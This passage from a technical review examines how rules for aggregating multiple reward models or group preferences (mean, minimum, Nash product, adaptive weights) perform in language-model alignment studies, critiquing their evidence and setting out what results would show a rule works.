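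It is also unclear what the Nash product computed, because preference models often give negative scores and Williams doesn't explain how training handled them. With twelve models, the twelfth root is undefined if an odd number of scores are negative. (The paper's list of principles has thirteen entries, and a thirteenth root would be defined.) If an even number are negative, the minus signs cancel, so two scores of −3 and ten of 1 give 1.20, the same as two scores of +3 and ten of 1. If Williams exponentiated the scores first, the rule was equivalent to the plain mean, which would explain a tie between the two.

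Crowdworkers also compared models in live conversations, giving more than 4,200 judgements in each of two experiments. They preferred a Llama 2 7B policy trained with MORLAIF to one trained on a single preference model by a large margin. Both experiments used only the weighted mean, so they support splitting preferences into principles but don't test the other rules. Williams suggests that the benefit comes more from the split than from how the scores are combined. In comparisons judged by GPT-4-Turbo, the benefit also shrank as the models got larger.

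### Consensus statements rated by the people they were written for

*Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues, 2022) tested three rules on groups of four or five people in the UK. Each person wrote an opinion on a political question, such as whether to lower speed limits. A 70-billion-parameter language model generated 16 candidate consensus statements from these opinions. A reward model then used each person's opinion to predict how much they would agree with each statement. The rule, a welfare function, combined the predictions to pick a statement, and the same people rated their agreement with it from 1 to 7.

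This design isolates the rule well, because the language model and the reward model were the same throughout and choosing from 16 candidates limits the divergence to 1.8 nats under every rule. The researchers used the actual ratings to calculate each group's welfare under all three rules: the mean, the Nash product and the minimum. If the rules worked as intended, the statements picked by each rule would score highest under that rule. For example, those picked by the minimum would have the highest minimum rating.

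None of the rules showed the expected advantage. In the only comparison whose 95% interval excluded chance, statements picked by the mean had a higher lowest rating than statements picked by the minimum, the opposite of what was expected.

Bakker and colleagues think this is partly because the mean already raised the agreement of the strongest dissenters, leaving little for the other rules to improve. Prediction errors could also explain why the minimum did worse. Suppose the 16 statements differ only in general quality, with a standard deviation of 1, so that everyone prefers the same statement, and the predictions for five people have independent errors of the same size. The average of the five predictions has an error of 0.45, while the lowest has an error of 0.67. On average, the mean would pick a statement about 1.6 points better than a random one, and the minimum would pick one about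 1.5 points better. The mean would therefore be better for everyone in the group, including the least satisfied member.

The scores may not have had a common zero either, because the reward model learned only from pairs of statements rated by the same person. Bakker and colleagues assumed for simplicity that scores were comparable between people. If the scores weren't comparable, the minimum may often have been the score of whoever had the lowest offset.

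Leaving people's opinions out of the prompt had a larger effect than changing the welfare function, which had almost none. When the researchers left out some people's opinions without telling them, those people's agreement was 0.47 points lower on the seven-point scale (95% interval 0.21 to 0.73). Their ratings of the statements' quality hardly changed.

### Minimum, maximum, mean and adaptive weights

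*A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2025) compared four rules by using PPO to train an instruction-tuned, 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. As in the later tests of APPA, the groups were countries in the Pew surveys. The adaptive rule is an earlier version of the one in APPA. It returns to the plain mean once the fairness index reaches 0.9, whereas APPA's threshold is 0.99. Two groups with scores of 0.8 and 0.4 have an index of exactly 0.9, so the earlier rule can stop protecting a group that scores half as much as another.

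The clearest results come from ranking survey answers. The table shows scores for policies trained on the Borda reward, which gives the same kind of credit for correct positions as the reward in the APPA tests.

| Rule | Fairness index | Average score | Lowest country's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised training only | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| Adaptive | 0.95 | 0.61 | 0.45 |
| Minimum | 0.91 | 0.53 | 0.44 |
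| Mean | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| Maximum | 0.92 | 0.54 | 0.45 |

The mean did best for the worst-served country, and the minimum did worst of the four rules. Even the maximum, which follows the best-served country, did as well as the adaptive rule. In their discussion, Srewa and colleagues credit the adaptive rule with the highest worst-country score, 0.61, but their table lists 0.61 as its average score and 0.45 as its lowest. They report no intervals, and the four rules' worst-country scores differ by only 0.03. The adaptive rule also had a higher average score than the mean rule, which is supposed to maximize the average, so at least some of the differences probably come from chance or from how well each run trained.

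The other task was to predict each answer's share. When the reward was the cosine similarity between the predicted and target shares, the adaptive rule and the mean gave the same results to two decimal places on many measures. The fairness index was 0.99, far above the threshold, so the adaptive rule was probably just taking the mean for most of training. Srewa and colleagues recommend this reward together with the adaptive rule, but the results support the mean equally well.

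Some of the other rewards in this task were distances, for which lower is better. The published formulas take the minimum of these distances without reversing the sign. As written, they would therefore select the best-served country instead of the worst-served one.

The fairness index measures only how equal the countries' scores are, so it can be high even when every country is served poorly. In one set of runs, the index was 1.00 under all four rules on a measure that counts a ranking as correct only if every position is right, although the worst-served country's score was 0.28.

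### When the rules should agree

If one response gets the highest score from every reward model, the mean and the minimum both select it, apart from ties. The Nash product also selects it if all gains are positive. The rules can differ only if the reward models rank responses differently.

Even then, they often agree. Take two reward models whose standardized scores a and b are normally distributed with correlation ρ. The minimum is the mean minus half the gap between the scores, and these two parts are independent. The mean has variance (1 + ρ)/2, and half the gap has variance 0.363 × (1 − ρ)/2, where 0.363 is 1 − 2/π. The correlation between the mean and the minimum is therefore

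√((1 + ρ) / (1 + ρ + 0.363 × (1 − ρ)))

| Correlation between the two reward models | Correlation between their mean and minimum |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.99 |
| 0.5 | 0.94 |
| 0 | 0.86 |
| −0.5 | 0.69 |
| −0.9 | 0.36 |

Even when two objectives are unrelated, the correlation between the rules is 0.86. The choice of rule matters much more when responses that please one group tend to displease the other. Some of MORLAIF's principles were fairly strongly correlated, which may be one reason its rules did equally well.

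*GT-HarmBench* (2026), which tests how language models choose in two-player games, also found that the sum of the players' payoffs, the minimum and the Nash product largely agreed on the best outcomes. Its main results therefore use only the sum. The rules differed in the game of Chicken, where each player wants the other to give way. If both players get 3 when they cooperate, but one gets 1 by giving way while the other gets 5, both outcomes add up to 6. Cooperation still scores higher on the minimum, by 3 to 1, and on the product, by 9 to 5 if gains are counted from zero.

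During training, the correlations that count are those among the policy's own responses. From the covariance rule that Lu and Jiang proved, the change in objective m under a weighted sum with weights λⱼ is roughly proportional to

Σ λⱼ Cov(rₘ, rⱼ)

If all the covariances are positive, any positive weights improve every objective at first, and the weights only affect how fast each one improves. The covariances can change sign as the policy changes, so objectives that improve together early in training may conflict later.

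COVER, the paper's own method, had a visible effect only where the objectives conflicted. With fixed weights, accuracy on the math benchmark MATH-500 fell 14.9 percentage points from its peak, compared with 10.1 points with COVER. On GSM8K, where all the objectives improved together, COVER's final score on each objective was either better than the fixed-weight score or within 0.02 of it. Whether the objectives conflicted also depended on the model. Accuracy fell for all but one of the models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, so a comparison of rules on one model may not carry over to another.

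Lee, Cho and Park (*Which Preferences to Train On?*, 2026) found that the choice of training weights matters for only some pairs of objectives. They trained a policy that takes the desired weights in its prompt, for example 80% harmless and 20% helpful. Training mostly on nearly equal weights was enough for harmlessness and helpfulness. For humour and helpfulness, it collapsed the range of trade-offs the policy could produce, and training on more extreme weights restored the range.

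### Predicting conflict before training

Researchers could check whether the objectives conflict before they compare rules. Tsoi and Dönmez (2026) tested two measures of conflict that take little compute in *Which Objectives Need a Dial?* One is the conflict rate, the share of response pairs for which two objectives favour different responses. The other is the correlation between the objectives' scores on responses written by the reference policy.

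They paired helpfulness with other objectives and used a version of DPO to train 7-billion-parameter language models on a weighted combination of each pair. People labelled the HelpSteer dataset, and GPT-4 labelled UltraFeedback. The last column shows how often both objectives improved over the reference policy.

| Dataset and second objective | Correlation | Conflict rate | Both improved |
|---|---|---|---|
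| HelpSteer, correctness | 0.98 | 2.7% | at every weight |
| HelpSteer, coherence | 0.91 | 6.7% | at every weight |
| HelpSteer, complexity | 0.10 | 20.2% | at 2 of 5 weights |
| HelpSteer, longer answers | −0.16 | 22.6% | at one weight |
| HelpSteer, shorter answers | 0.16 | 77.4% | never |
| UltraFeedback, honesty | 0.85 | 18.1% | never |
| UltraFeedback, instruction-following | 0.88 | 16.4% | never |
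| UltraFeedback, truthfulness | 0.81 | 19.2% | never |

On HelpSteer, the measures mostly predicted the outcome. For shorter answers, they gave different predictions, and the conflict rate was more accurate. On UltraFeedback, the high correlations suggested that both objectives would improve, but they never did.

Length and repetition explain at least part of this failure. Some UltraFeedback policies wrote answers averaging about 970 words, and more than 95% of the answers repeated a four-word sequence. When Tsoi and Dönmez generated new answers from the same policies with repetition controls, scores on both objectives rose by 0.10 to 0.15, so some of the apparent conflict came from how the policies generated text. The controls barely changed the HelpSteer scores. The same reward model scored both sets of answers, though, so the test can't show whether the answers improved or the reward model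 just gives repetitive text lower scores.

Each setting had only one training run, and every policy used a weighted sum, so the study doesn't show whether conflict predicts a gap between the mean and minimum rules. The formula above suggests it should. Helpfulness and correctness have a correlation of 0.98, so the two rules would give almost identical rankings, and we couldn't learn anything about either rule from a tie between them.

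### Choices made before any rule applies

The way researchers collect and process ratings can change a policy as much as the aggregation rule does. For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (AAAI 2026), Ali, Zhao and colleagues collected 27,375 ratings from 1,095 people in the US and Germany. Several people rated each response on a five-point scale for toxicity, emotional awareness and three other qualities. The researchers fine-tuned seven models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, mostly using DPO. GPT-4o-mini scored the results and agreed with human experts 85% of the time.

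The table shows how much toxicity fell, compared with the models before fine-tuning, when the researchers handled disagreement between raters in different ways.

| Ratings used for training | Fall in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Every rating | 0.242 |
| Average rating for each response | 0.229 |
| Majority vote | 0.158 |
| One rater per response | 0.146 |
| Only responses with full agreement | 0.039 |

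Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement contains useful information, but the rules they compared also seem to have produced different amounts of data. Raters disagreed about roughly 85% of the responses, so requiring full agreement would discard most of the dataset. Keeping every rating gives about three labels per response instead of one. Comparing the average with the majority vote is fairer because both give at most one label per response. The average still did considerably better, which supports their conclusion.

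The rating scale had a smaller effect. Toxicity fell by 0.242 with the full five-point scale, by 0.225 when the researchers merged the ratings into three levels, and by 0.198 with two. The two-level version left out neutral ratings, so it also had less data.

The raters' backgrounds made a difference even with equal amounts of data. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than models trained on men's. On emotional awareness, models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher than those trained on conservatives', and models trained on White participants' ratings scored 0.046 higher than those trained on Black participants'. GPT-4o-mini scored emotional awareness, and its scoring may be closer to some groups' views than to others', so these scores don't show whose feedback was better. Raters within each group also disagreed a great deal, so one reward model per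 demographic group would still average over real differences.

The training algorithm mattered too. When the researchers trained for low toxicity and emotional awareness together, toxicity fell by 0.159 with DPO but only by 0.020 with GRPO. The handling of disagreement also matters, because an aggregation rule cannot protect a minority view that a majority vote has already removed from the labels. A fair test of aggregation rules therefore has to use the same raters, scale, handling of disagreement and algorithm for every rule.

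### What would count as evidence

These results would show that a rule did its job:

- The worst-off group does better than under the mean of the same reward models, at the same divergence from the reference policy, and the interval over several training runs excludes zero.
- The gain is large where the groups' scores conflict and close to zero where they agree.
- The average falls by an amount that the researchers report and can defend.
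- For an ensemble meant to prevent overoptimization, a measure of quality from outside the ensemble improves.

These results would not:

- The policy beats one trained on a single pooled reward model.
- The fairness index rises but the lowest group's score does not.
- The worst-off group's score rises only according to the reward model used in training.
- Two rules tie on objectives that hardly conflict, or in the eyes of a judge who gives only an overall verdict. Such a tie doesn't show that the rules are equivalent either.
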